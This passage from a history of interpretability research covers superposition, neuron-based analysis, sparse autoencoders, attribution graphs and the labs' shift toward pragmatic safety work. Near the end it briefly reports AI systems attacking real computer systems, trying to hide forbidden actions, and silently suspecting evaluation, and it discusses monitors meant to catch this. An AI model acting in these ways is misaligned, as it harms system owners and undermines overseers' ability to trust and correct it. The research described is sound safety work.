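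Features with several dimensions are a milder exception, and there is good evidence for them, such as the loop that Fel and colleagues found for curve orientation in InceptionV1. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability team distinguishes the assumption that each feature has one dimension from the assumption that representations are linear in the mathematical sense, and considers the second much more important. If features turn out to have several dimensions, most existing methods need little change and the work might even get easier, whereas researchers have to start again if representations aren't mathematically linear. The curve loop is evidence against the first assumption but not obviously against the second. It also makes features harder to count, which is a problem because the definition of superposition depends on being able to count them.

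### The 2026 case for neurons

The toy models were meant to explain why so many neurons in language models were hard to interpret, but by late 2026 several researchers were arguing that most of them are interpretable. Arora and colleagues had already found that circuits made of neurons are about as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Cammarata went further and argued that researchers should study neurons directly, without first training a second model to separate the features mixed together in them.

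In many current language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, so it can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Cammarata counts the positive and negative "poles" separately. In preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent aren't yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

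The offshoots are central to Cammarata's argument. One neuron began training as a detector for the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it responded to unrelated things. Cammarata calls this process "recursive generalization" and thinks it explains most of what still looks polysemantic.

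He acknowledges how much the 90 per cent figure depends on judgement. It changes with what one counts as a single thing and how weak an activation one includes. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines, which could count as one thing or several.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper that Cammarata co-wrote. On each token, they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the selected experts to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. They also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use it, and grouped these connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

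They then had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested whether the descriptions could predict the neurons' activity. A judge model given a description could distinguish text that made the neuron fire from random text 95 per cent of the time, though this is a fairly easy test because random text rarely resembles the right topic. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73 per cent as much of the damage from removing the neuron as the best possible replacement of this kind would. The descriptions also helped agents write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

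These results fit the toy models better than one might expect. In the absolute-value network, many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and others with small weights, so their strongest activations came almost entirely from one feature, while weaker activations had many causes. Elhage and colleagues noted in 2022 that neurons in language models often behave this way. The new evidence is that weak activations contribute little to the model's performance, at least on average.

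### What a neuron adds

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, examines what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, is active for a question about the password cracker John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two inputs are unrelated, so the neuron is polysemantic by the standard of 2020. But in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", and an automated description of when it fires had left this out.

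Shone and Dunlap read what a neuron adds using the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates how a small change in the residual stream would affect the model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

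The 1 per cent figure counts against the kind of sharing in the absolute-value network. A neuron always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation. If two unrelated features share a neuron as they did there, the neuron changes both of their outputs every time it fires, and unrelated concepts should often appear together. However, the figure refers to sampled cases, so it can't be compared directly with Cammarata's 90 per cent of poles. It also depends on the J-lens, which might miss a weak second concept. The lens averages over many token positions, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average.

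In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons chosen to detect harmful text did so better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with chosen neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

### Objections to the new evidence

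The sparsity result from Tigges and colleagues comes from one model and excludes that model's "shared expert", a block of neurons that runs on every token. When inneratom-ai included this block, the same procedure kept about 18 per cent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together brought the share needed down to 12 per cent.

inneratom-ai also questioned whether neurons in mixture-of-experts models are as selective as they look. In such models, a component called the router decides which tokens each expert sees. In two other models of this type, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as the router did. Much of the apparent cleanness there came from the sorting. inneratom-ai hadn't yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, or tested the 90 per cent estimate.

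Another objection concerns the choice of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters argues that reverse engineering is meant to predict how a model behaves in unfamiliar situations, so descriptions should also work on gibberish, new patterns the model must learn from its prompt, and attempts to bypass its safety training. Ordinary text contains few such cases, so a method could fail on all of them and still score well.

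### Which earlier claims are in trouble

The 2020 evidence for superposition has weakened the most. Cammarata, who worked with Olah to find the car circuit described in *Zoom In*, now reports that no later neuron recovers the car signal from the dog neurons. Without such a neuron, the mixing doesn't save the network any neurons. Cammarata also never saw a second circuit like it and knows of no published one.

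He also trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. They didn't mix more unrelated features, as they should have if small networks coped with a shortage of neurons that way. Most of the toy experiments couldn't have produced these broader categories, because their features were independent and had no category in common. Toy networks trained on correlated features did merge related features into one direction when they were short of room. So the toy models may have been right about what networks can do but wrong to usually assume that features are independent.

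The claim that neurons in language models are mostly unreadable, which led Anthropic to look for other units, is now doubtful too. But the new work supports the more basic claim in *Zoom In* that people can understand individual neurons deep inside a network.

Superposition remains even if neurons are clean. If we count a neuron's positive and negative signs separately, it can represent two unrelated features, as in the antipodal arrangement from the toy models. The residual stream is a stronger case because a deep model has far more neurons than the stream has dimensions, so the neurons' output vectors can't all be at right angles. If most neurons have distinct meanings, the stream must hold more features than dimensions, and interference weights remain a problem for anyone tracing connections through it.

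The safety argument of 2022 also required a complete list of features, which the new results do not provide. If researchers explain 90 per cent of poles and treat weak activations as unimportant because removing them barely changes the average loss, they could still miss a mechanism that matters only on rare inputs.

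## From toy models to large sparse-autoencoder projects

In June 2022, shortly before *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared, Elhage and colleagues tried the first of their three strategies for dealing with superposition, which was to train networks without it. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) pointed out that a network's designers can choose an architecture that is easier to reverse engineer.

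### An activation function designed for interpretability

Most transformers of the time used an activation function called GeLU, which is close to x · sigmoid(1.7x) and acts on each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with a softmax over the whole layer and called the result a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Large activations now suppress small ones:

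SoLU(4, 1, 4, 1) ≈ (2, 0, 2, 0)

SoLU(4, 0, 0, 0) ≈ (4, 0, 0, 0)

SoLU(1, 1, 1, 1) = (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼)

A feature with its own neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size. This favors networks whose features line up with their neurons.

On its own, SoLU made the models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Adding another layer normalisation after it removed this loss in performance. With that change, models with up to 64 layers and 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary ones less than 5 per cent larger or smaller.

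To test interpretability, some of the paper's authors looked at 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model they came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, reading about 20 snippets of text that strongly activated it. They called a neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35 per cent of neurons were interpretable without SoLU and about 60 per cent with it. At 64 layers the figures were 33 and 42 per cent, a difference of five or six neurons that could easily be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but without SoLU scored about halfway between the standard and SoLU models, so the improvement was not all due to SoLU.

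The team could now interpret many neurons in early MLP layers, where it had made almost no progress before. It found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Near the output, one neuron fired on "st" and made "rag" more likely, which helps the model spell out "stragglers".

Unfortunately, the extra normalisation probably let superposition back in. Because layer normalisation rescales each vector, it enlarges whatever SoLU has shrunk. For the same reason,

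LN(x · softmax(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

and the denominator of the softmax has no effect on what the model finally computes. A feature spread over many neurons can therefore still matter whenever no feature with its own neuron drowns it out. One author checked this on a neuron for the words "left" and "right", sorting about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. After the normalisation, weak activations were much more likely to have nothing to do with either word. The check was informal and not blind, but Elhage and colleagues considered the effect too striking to dismiss. Someone who looked only at the activations before the normalisation would miss these features and might think they understood the whole layer.

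Elhage and colleagues took this as the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for superposition, since performance recovered once the model could use superposition again. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they had originally added the normalisation to improve training, and it may have done that too.

They later cautioned that the test was limited because a neuron's strong activations show little about whether it has one meaning overall, especially in a network designed to make those activations clean. The 2026 work on neurons reopened the question by finding that weak activations contribute little to a model's average performance.

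### How a sparse autoencoder works

The second way out, finding the feature directions in an ordinary network, leaves the model alone. The toy networks squeezed a long list of features into a short list of numbers, and a sparse autoencoder tries to recover the long list. It takes a layer's activation vector x and computes the strength of each of F features, where F is usually much larger than the number of dimensions:

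f_i(x) = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

It then rebuilds the vector from the features' directions d_i:

x̂ = c + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

The e's, d's, b's and c are all learned. In the version that Anthropic later used on a large model, training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x) ‖d_i‖

averaged over many activation vectors. The first term measures the reconstruction error. Without the second, an autoencoder with this many features could copy its input in countless ways, most of them meaningless. The second term, called an L1 penalty, charges for every active feature in proportion to its strength, so it favours explanations that use only a few. Including the length of d_i prevents a cheat in which the autoencoder makes f_i tiny and d_i very long.

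The penalty also distorts the autoencoder's estimates of feature strength. If one feature with a direction of length 1 is present at strength a, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. The autoencoder therefore underestimates each feature's strength by λ/2 and drops features weaker than that. With λ = 5, a true strength of 10 becomes 7.5, and anything below 2.5 becomes zero.

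Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture tried this within months of the toy paper. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022), they generated artificial activations from features they had chosen, so they could check whether an autoencoder recovered them. To their surprise, a single hidden layer and an L1 penalty were enough.

This was an easy case, because they had built the data from sparse sums of fixed directions, as the method assumes. According to *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models*, the method struggled on real models at first. *A small update to the sparse coding interim research report*, a set of slides that its authors called "very small and scrappy", reported some promising results on a tiny language model. Conjecture's code was proprietary, so others rewrote the toy experiment and published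 their version. Trenton Bricken reproduced it at Anthropic.

### From 512 neurons to a commercial model

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained the autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors and varied the number of features from 512 to about 131,000 (256 per neuron).

No further layer follows the neurons in such a model, so researchers can read from the weights which next tokens a feature makes more likely, if they set aside layer normalisation. They can then compare those tokens with the text that activates the feature.

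Some features corresponded to an easily recognised set of tokens, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. For these, Bricken and colleagues calculated how much more likely the tokens were when the feature was active. They examined weak activations as well as strong ones, which the SoLU test had not done. The features were fairly shallow, as expected from such a small model. A typical kind predicted nouns from a certain subject, such as biology, after the word "the".

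Hoagy Cunningham and others outside Anthropic independently reached a similar conclusion at about the same time, finding that autoencoder features were easier to interpret on average than neurons or the directions found by other standard methods. Cunningham later joined the Anthropic project that tested whether sparse autoencoders would work on a large model.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was then selling. They used the residual stream halfway through the model because it is smaller than an MLP layer, so working with it takes less compute, and because they expected to find abstract features there.

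| Features | Share that never activated in 10 million tokens | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11 |

Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. The largest autoencoder had only about 12 million working features. In June 2024, about two weeks after Anthropic's paper, OpenAI published results from an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4.

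Templeton and colleagues began their evaluation with a few simple features. They had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate how well about a thousand text samples per feature matched a description of that feature. Samples with strong activations nearly always matched, while those with weak activations matched less well. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, fired weakly for other San Francisco landmarks. It also responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions in several other languages, although the autoencoder was trained only on activations from text.

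A feature for errors in code is a better test, since it is easy to describe too broadly or too narrowly. It fired on "rihgt" typed for "right" in Python, C or Scheme, but not on the same typo in English prose. It also fired on division by zero. When the researchers forced it to a high value on correct code, the model invented an error message. When they forced it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the mistake.

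These interventions show that the directions can control behaviour, though often at strengths that never occur naturally. The model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the researchers set the bridge feature to ten times its usual maximum. Removing features that are active at their natural strength gives better evidence of what the model normally does. In one example, the model had to complete a sentence about how John feels after he says he wants to be alone. The two features that did most to make "sad" more likely than "happy" represented sadness and a wish to be alone.

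Templeton and colleagues also compared randomly chosen features and neurons. The features were clearly easier to interpret on average, and for 82 per cent of the features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argued that the correlations were remarkably high and disputed the claim that there were no strongly correlated neurons. Later work on what neurons write to the residual stream showed that the comparison also depends on how one describes a neuron.

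### How far from a complete list

The group's 2022 safety argument required a list of all the features in a model. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them in the largest autoencoder. The reconstruction may still have contained information about the others, because several broader features can identify something together, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" identify New York City. But a researcher looking for one feature per concept would have found gaps.

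Whether a chemical element, city, animal or food had a feature depended closely on how often it appeared in text. An autoencoder would need roughly a billion working features before it was likely to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

A billion features is about 80 times as many as the largest autoencoder had. If each feature has to appear a certain number of times before the autoencoder learns it, the amount of training data should grow in proportion to the number of features. The computation needed for training is proportional to the number of features times the amount of data, so reaching a billion features with the same method would take roughly 7,000 times as much computation. Better training could reduce this by wasting fewer features, but only by a limited factor.

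Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception, power-seeking and biological weapons but, like Elhage and colleagues in 2022, warned against reading much into the mere existence of such features.

### Interpretability as engineering

For *Softmax Linear Units*, Nelson Elhage implemented and trained the models using Anthropic's existing infrastructure. He, Tristan Hume and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, systematically analyzed the neurons. Looking at all 660 neurons for a minute or two each takes 11 to 22 hours. At one minute each, the 12 million working features from Claude 3 Sonnet would take one person about a hundred working years, so the team needed a language model to do most of the rating.

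Training the autoencoders also became a large project. According to *4 lessons from Anthropic on scaling interpretability*, a summary of a discussion among Anthropic's researchers, the mathematics carried over easily to larger models but the software didn't. The early autoencoders fit on a single graphics processor, but the later ones needed many, so the team had to work out how to divide the parameters among machines. This work needs engineers as much as scientists, and the team included both.

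*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, written by a member of another team that trained sparse autoencoders, describes the design of Anthropic's autoencoders as almost identical to what both teams had used eight months earlier, apart from having many more features for each dimension. Templeton and colleagues treated the rest of the work as a standard machine learning problem. They trained autoencoders of various sizes, found that the loss fell predictably as they used more computation, and used this trend to choose settings for the largest run.

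The team also changed. Scaling sparse autoencoders became one of its main priorities after October 2023. Elhage and Neel Nanda, two core researchers on SoLU, did not co-author either Monosemanticity paper, while Olah, Hume and Tom Henighan co-authored both. In the circuits thread, researchers had started from a particular neuron or a strange bump in a curve and asked what caused it. Much of the new work went into making a general tool larger and more efficient. This let the team look at far more of a model, but made it rely on a measure of whether the tool was improving.

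### The trouble with measuring success

Templeton and colleagues had no gold standard for judging a set of features, so they used the training loss. Autoencoders with a low loss tended to have interpretable features. But the loss measures how accurate and sparse the reconstruction is, and neither is the same as finding the units a model uses.

Even the reconstruction was poor by one reasonable standard. In July 2024, Lucius Bushnaq estimated that when the best autoencoders of the time were used to reconstruct a model's residual stream at one layer, and the reconstruction replaced the original, the model usually predicted text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Papers had made the damage look smaller by reporting the loss on a linear scale. An increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because reversing it takes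 far more training. Tracing a circuit could also require autoencoders at several layers at once, which would add to the damage. Nanda agreed in substance but replied that it is hard to convert loss into computation accurately, and that nobody really knew how to evaluate an autoencoder's quality.

Interpretability scores have a different problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) compares autoencoders for trained transformers with autoencoders for transformers with random weights. The standard quality measures gave broadly similar results for both, across model sizes and layers. A random transformer hasn't learned anything, but its activations still reflect the words in its input, so an autoencoder can find directions that correspond to recognisable kinds of text. High scores are therefore weak evidence that the features play a part in anything the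 model has learned. The experiments that changed the code-error feature are much better evidence, because they tested how the feature affects the model's behaviour.

### A return to circuits

A sparse autoencoder finds features but doesn't show how weights connect them into circuits, and understanding those connections was the other half of the 2020 programme. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain that an autoencoder feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear activation function. Anyone tracing a connection through an MLP layer has to account for all of those neurons.

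A transcoder gets around this by imitating the MLP layer. It has the same wide, sparse hidden layer as an autoencoder, but it learns to predict what the MLP layer will output from what goes in. Each feature reads from the residual stream along one direction, e_j, and writes to it along another, d_j. If feature i comes before feature j at the same token, its direct contribution to feature j is

f_i · (d_i · e_j)

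The dot product is a fixed weight between two features, much like the virtual weights of the 2021 framework.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers built attribution graphs by replacing a model's MLP layers with an extended kind of transcoder, whose features could write to every later layer. They kept the attention patterns fixed for a given prompt and added error terms for whatever the transcoders missed. This made the input to each feature a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors, and the graph kept the largest. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found features for Texas among the steps leading to the answer "Austin". They swapped these for features of another state to check that the answer changed to that state's capital.

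This was a return to the circuits of 2020, in a model that people used every day. But each graph describes one prompt, while the curve circuit describes how ten neurons behave on any image. The graphs also hold the attention patterns fixed, so they don't explain why the model attended where it did. Kamath and colleagues later worked on this gap. Outsiders soon got tools of their own, as they had with Microscope. The hosts of Latent Space presented a public notebook and a website for making and exploring such graphs in *The Utility of Interpretability*, an interview with Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic.

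### Two teams change course

In May 2024 the main obstacle seemed to be shrinking. A commenter on Stephen Casper's *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE research circa May* quoted Olah as telling the New York Times that many challenges remained, but that the one that had seemed scariest no longer did.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also worked extensively on sparse autoencoders, and in early 2025 it published disappointing results from using them on practical tasks. The main task was detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Simple linear probes trained for this did better than classifiers built from autoencoder features, particularly on kinds of request missing from the training data. The team decided to give autoencoders lower priority.

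That December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Over the past year, their team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering, and it now wanted to work directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. It would choose problems where interpretability researchers had an advantage and measure progress by experiment. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda's first example of influential work was Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being evaluated. Nanda had helped write the transformer framework in 2021, so he knew the original programme well when he changed his mind.

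Anthropic's team made the same shift a year later. Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team had historically tried to explain a network's mechanisms completely by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now focuses on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models do at other levels of detail.

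Most of Lindsey's reasons concern the models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss more. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to find out why. But Lindsey also acknowledges that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text has proved tractable.

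One tool for such translation is itself an autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. The information passes through ordinary text instead of a sparse list of features. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers confirmed their case studies with other methods, because training rewards a description for helping the second model rebuild the vector and not directly for being faithful. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind on its products, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

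### Premature or mistaken

People who think the original aim was sound but premature can point out that nobody has shown it's impossible. The autoencoders found features that changed a large model's behaviour as predicted, and the attribution graphs connected such features into circuits. Lindsey's reasons for the change are largely about urgency. A team with 18 months to make a difference should choose differently from one with ten years, even if both believe complete explanation is possible. Some of the work also takes much less human effort now that AI agents can label neurons and run experiments on them.

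The argument that the aim was mistaken starts by questioning whether a model's features can be listed completely. A single San Francisco feature split into two in a larger autoencoder and into eleven in a still larger one. The method doesn't define where this splitting should stop, which would make sense if a model had no single correct list of features. Anthropic's team also found new concepts as the autoencoders grew, such as a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest one, so the larger autoencoders did more than split existing features. But without a natural stopping point, nobody can show that a list is complete.

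Cammarata takes a position between these two. He thinks the field took a detour when it stopped studying neurons and circuits directly and started from a theory of what features should be like, with increasingly sophisticated methods for extracting them. If he is right, the 2022 diagnosis was wrong and the 2020 plan deserves another attempt. His evidence for language models is still preliminary, and readable neurons alone wouldn't explain how millions of them work together. Elhage and colleagues had made the same point in *Softmax Linear Units*, warning that even a correct label for every neuron would not explain the whole model.

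There is strong evidence against using sparse autoencoders to list everything in a model, since they take a lot of compute to scale, miss rare concepts, and often do worse than a simple probe on practical tasks. The evidence against reverse engineering in general is much weaker, because the successful circuits, from curve detectors to the Dallas example, each cover a small part of a network, and nobody has found a limit to how many such parts people or AI agents could explain.

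The new aims are also narrower. A description of one activation can reveal that a model suspects it is being tested, and a monitor can catch some bad behaviour as it happens, but neither can support the claim that Elhage and colleagues wanted to make in 2022, that a model would never deliberately deceive anyone on any input.

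## Who did the work, with what support, and how it was published

A few people had most of the ideas in the Circuits thread and Toy Models of Superposition, but they had much more to work with than the papers' reputation suggests. The papers are known as the work of a handful of people who looked at neurons and small matrices until they made sense, while Anthropic's later work on sparse autoencoders needed engineers, a computing cluster and a language model to rate the results.

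### Authors and core contributors

In each of the four papers below, the authors describe who did what.

| Paper | Published | Authors | People at the centre of the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zoom In* | March 2020 | 6 | 4 (Olah, Goh, Cammarata, Schubert) |
| *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* | December 2021 | 25 | 4 (Elhage, Olsson, Nanda, Olah) |
| *Toy Models of Superposition* | September 2022 | 16 | 5, besides Olah |
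| *Towards Monosemanticity* | October 2023 | 24 | 5 (Bricken, Templeton, Batson, Chen, Jermyn) |

The figures in the last column aren't strictly comparable. *Zoom In* doesn't mark core contributors, so its figure counts the people whose research the notes describe. The other two authors, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter, built tools. Olah isn't among the five core contributors to *Towards Monosemanticity*, although he ran some of the analyses and helped draft the text.

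The author lists also follow different rules. The framework's list includes many people who built Anthropic's training software, while *Toy Models* lists several of the same people in its acknowledgements instead, so the drop from 25 authors to 16 doesn't mean the company did less. But on any reasonable count, each paper had about four to six main contributors. Olah and four colleagues later wrote in the January 2024 *Circuits Updates* that their team had grown, and they were advertising more jobs by the April 2024 edition.

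The team's membership changed more than its size. Only Olah is an author of all four papers, and none of the five core contributors of 2023 was an author of the first three. Two of them had helped with *Toy Models*, though. Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, commented on it, and Trenton Bricken pointed out related work the team had missed. Carter, who had worked on *Zoom In*, was managing the Anthropic team by 2023.

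For *Zoom In*, Olah made the first attempts to explain neurons in terms of their weights. Gabriel Goh extended this work and found the first pattern that recurred across circuits, in which negative weights make neurons more specialised. Nick Cammarata then traced much larger circuits and did the detailed work on curves, while Ludwig Schubert analysed the high-low frequency detectors.

The four people behind the framework developed it over about a year of conversations and experiments. They thought it impossible to disentangle their contributions, but gave some examples. Nelson Elhage found neurons that seemed to erase information from the residual stream, which suggested treating the stream as a channel between layers. Catherine Olsson carefully characterised dozens of neurons and attention heads. Neel Nanda improved the account of how heads work together. Olah developed the basic ideas and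 discovered induction heads.

*Toy Models* gives more detail about who did what. Olah suggested the toy network, and Elhage ran the first experiments. Elhage noticed that the number of dimensions per feature stuck at one half, Olah defined the dimensionality of a single feature, and Elhage and Nicholas Schiefer investigated the shapes that the features formed. Martin Wattenberg contributed the theory behind the phase diagram and the first study of correlated features. Jared Kaplan had the idea of grouping the loss by the number of active features. Elhage also recognised that a complete list of features could matter for safety, and Dario Amodei helped develop that argument.

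By 2023 the jobs were more specialised. Bricken wrote the team's first sparse autoencoder and argued for the approach. He and Adly Templeton put so much work into refining it that their co-authors found it hard to convey how much. Brian Chen built the interface for browsing features. He also trained models whose neurons usually fired one at a time, but the neurons still had several meanings, which persuaded the team that this way of avoiding superposition was less promising. Joshua Batson compared features between models, and Jermyn scored a random sample of features by hand. Tom Henighan led the project, and Olah gave general research guidance.

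These accounts all come from people with a stake in who gets credit. Olah was the main writer of the first three papers. He ended his 2020 talk with a slide that attributed "all the good stuff" to his collaborators and anything badly wrong to himself. The contribution notes are probably more reliable, because they list who produced which results and the co-authors could object before publication. They are still weak evidence of how much one person's idea depended on another's.

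### What the company supplied

The framework drew on experiments with large models. According to Elhage and colleagues, most of Anthropic's technical staff contributed to the software for training such models efficiently and to the machine learning behind it. Henighan and Nova DasSarma ran the computing cluster, and DasSarma helped when interpretability research required unusual jobs.

The researchers also needed a way to examine the models' internals. With a small model, a researcher can open a notebook (a document that mixes code with its results) and attach a short function that reads a layer's activations. This is much harder when the model doesn't fit on one computer. Elhage wrote a tool called Garcon to solve this problem, with help from Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Olah. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described it in a short document published alongside the framework.

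A researcher gives Garcon the location of a saved model. Garcon works out how many graphics processors the model needs, loads it onto them, and lets the researcher connect from an ordinary notebook. The researcher can attach a function to any of the model's named points. The function can save the activations at that point or change them, for example by setting one neuron to zero. If it changes them, the rest of the model runs on the changed values.

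These functions run on the machines that hold the model, which makes large searches practical. To find the text that activates each neuron most, a researcher may have to run millions of passages through the model. Garcon can keep a running list of the top ten for each neuron and discard everything else. Sending every activation back to the notebook would make the search orders of magnitude slower.

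Garcon had only about 1,000 lines of code, but it relied heavily on software that Anthropic already had. The team used it for essentially all of its interpretability work, even on models small enough not to need it, because they could start a new experiment quickly when a model was already loaded. They published a description of Garcon and offered to talk to other laboratories, but the program was too closely tied to Anthropic's code to be much use elsewhere.

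Elhage and Olsson also built an internal website on top of Garcon. It showed the text that activated a given neuron and let users enter their own text to see how the activations and attention patterns changed. None of this appears in the framework paper, though the authors considered the website very important to how their thinking developed. Olsson's study of dozens of neurons and heads would have been much slower if she had needed to write new code for each one.

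Olah wrote PySvelte, a library for making interactive diagrams from Python, the programming language most researchers in the field use. Anthropic released it publicly. The library helped the team explore large amounts of data, and its diagrams could also run in a web page.

Nanda found out how much these tools mattered when he left. In the introduction to TransformerLens, his free library for studying the insides of language models, he recalls being extremely frustrated by the open-source tools available to him as an independent researcher. There was good software for training and running models, but little for this kind of work. He wrote the library for that reason and based its main features on Garcon. He has a reason to stress how bad the alternatives were, since he is promoting his own software, but the trouble he took to build a replacement supports his account.

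Nanda also wrote in another copy of the TransformerLens introduction that researchers don't need large models or much computing power, and that a small model in a notebook is enough for many important problems. This fits his complaint, which was mainly about a lack of software. But someone still has to test whether a result from a small model holds in a large one, and in 2021 few people outside the big laboratories could do that.

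Anthropic later released open-source code for its attribution graphs. Participants in its fellowship programme led that project, in collaboration with Decode Research.

Few people developed the theory, but their work took substantial resources. An outside group of four equally able people could have done the algebra in the framework, though they would have had much more trouble running the experiments that suggested which algebra was worth doing.

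### The project that needed almost nothing

*Toy Models of Superposition* is the main exception. Its network with 400 features and 30 dimensions has 12,000 weights, plus a bias for each feature, which is far fewer than a single attention head has in the framework's models. The program generates random numbers as training data while it runs. A single graphics processor is more than enough for this, and researchers at several institutions were able to repeat the main experiments by writing their own code based on an early draft.

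Elhage and colleagues also released a notebook that runs in Colab, Google's online notebook service. The team had originally written its experiments to run inside Anthropic's code, although the project didn't require it, and had to rewrite them for outside users. The notebook therefore reproduces only some of the diagrams.

The question behind the toy networks, however, came from the more expensive work on larger models. The Anthropic team had spent a year running into polysemantic neurons there, though someone without access to those models could have asked the same question after reading about such neurons in *Zoom In*.

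### Distill and the circuits thread

Volunteers ran Distill alongside their regular jobs. The journal's founders believed that scientists undervalued clear explanations, visualizations and interactive articles because these didn't count as real publications. They expected more people to make them if a journal published them, because people could then get academic credit for the work. In an editorial update, the journal described its main service to the community as "legitimizing non-traditional research artifacts" (Distill, 2018).

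Interactive diagrams suit this kind of research particularly well. Elhage and colleagues argued in the framework paper that people who can't see inside a network have to rely on summary statistics, which are a very limited way to understand something so complicated. An interactive paper can let readers choose which examples to look at, while an ordinary paper only has room for a few that the authors picked.

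The natural subject for an article about circuits was a single circuit or a small family of neurons, which is a strange and narrow topic for a machine learning paper. Distill therefore tried out a "thread", a collection of short, early-stage articles on one topic, with critical comments from experts in neighbouring fields and a public Slack channel. Anyone could suggest an article, and previous authors in the thread decided whether to include it. An uninvolved editor stepped in only if those authors disagreed. The editors thought the format might turn out great or terrible, and planned to try two threads before deciding.

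In his mid-2020 talk, Olah said that the Slack channel had more than 300 members, about 20 of them active, and that about 10 researchers from several institutions were working on circuits projects. He also mentioned several unpublished drafts.

Few of these people became authors. The thread has nine articles, published between March 2020 and April 2021, and Distill credits nine people, six of whom had written *Zoom In*. The editors had invited expert commentary, but the thread's page lists only the nine articles. The team had also planned three articles on curve detectors, but only two are listed.

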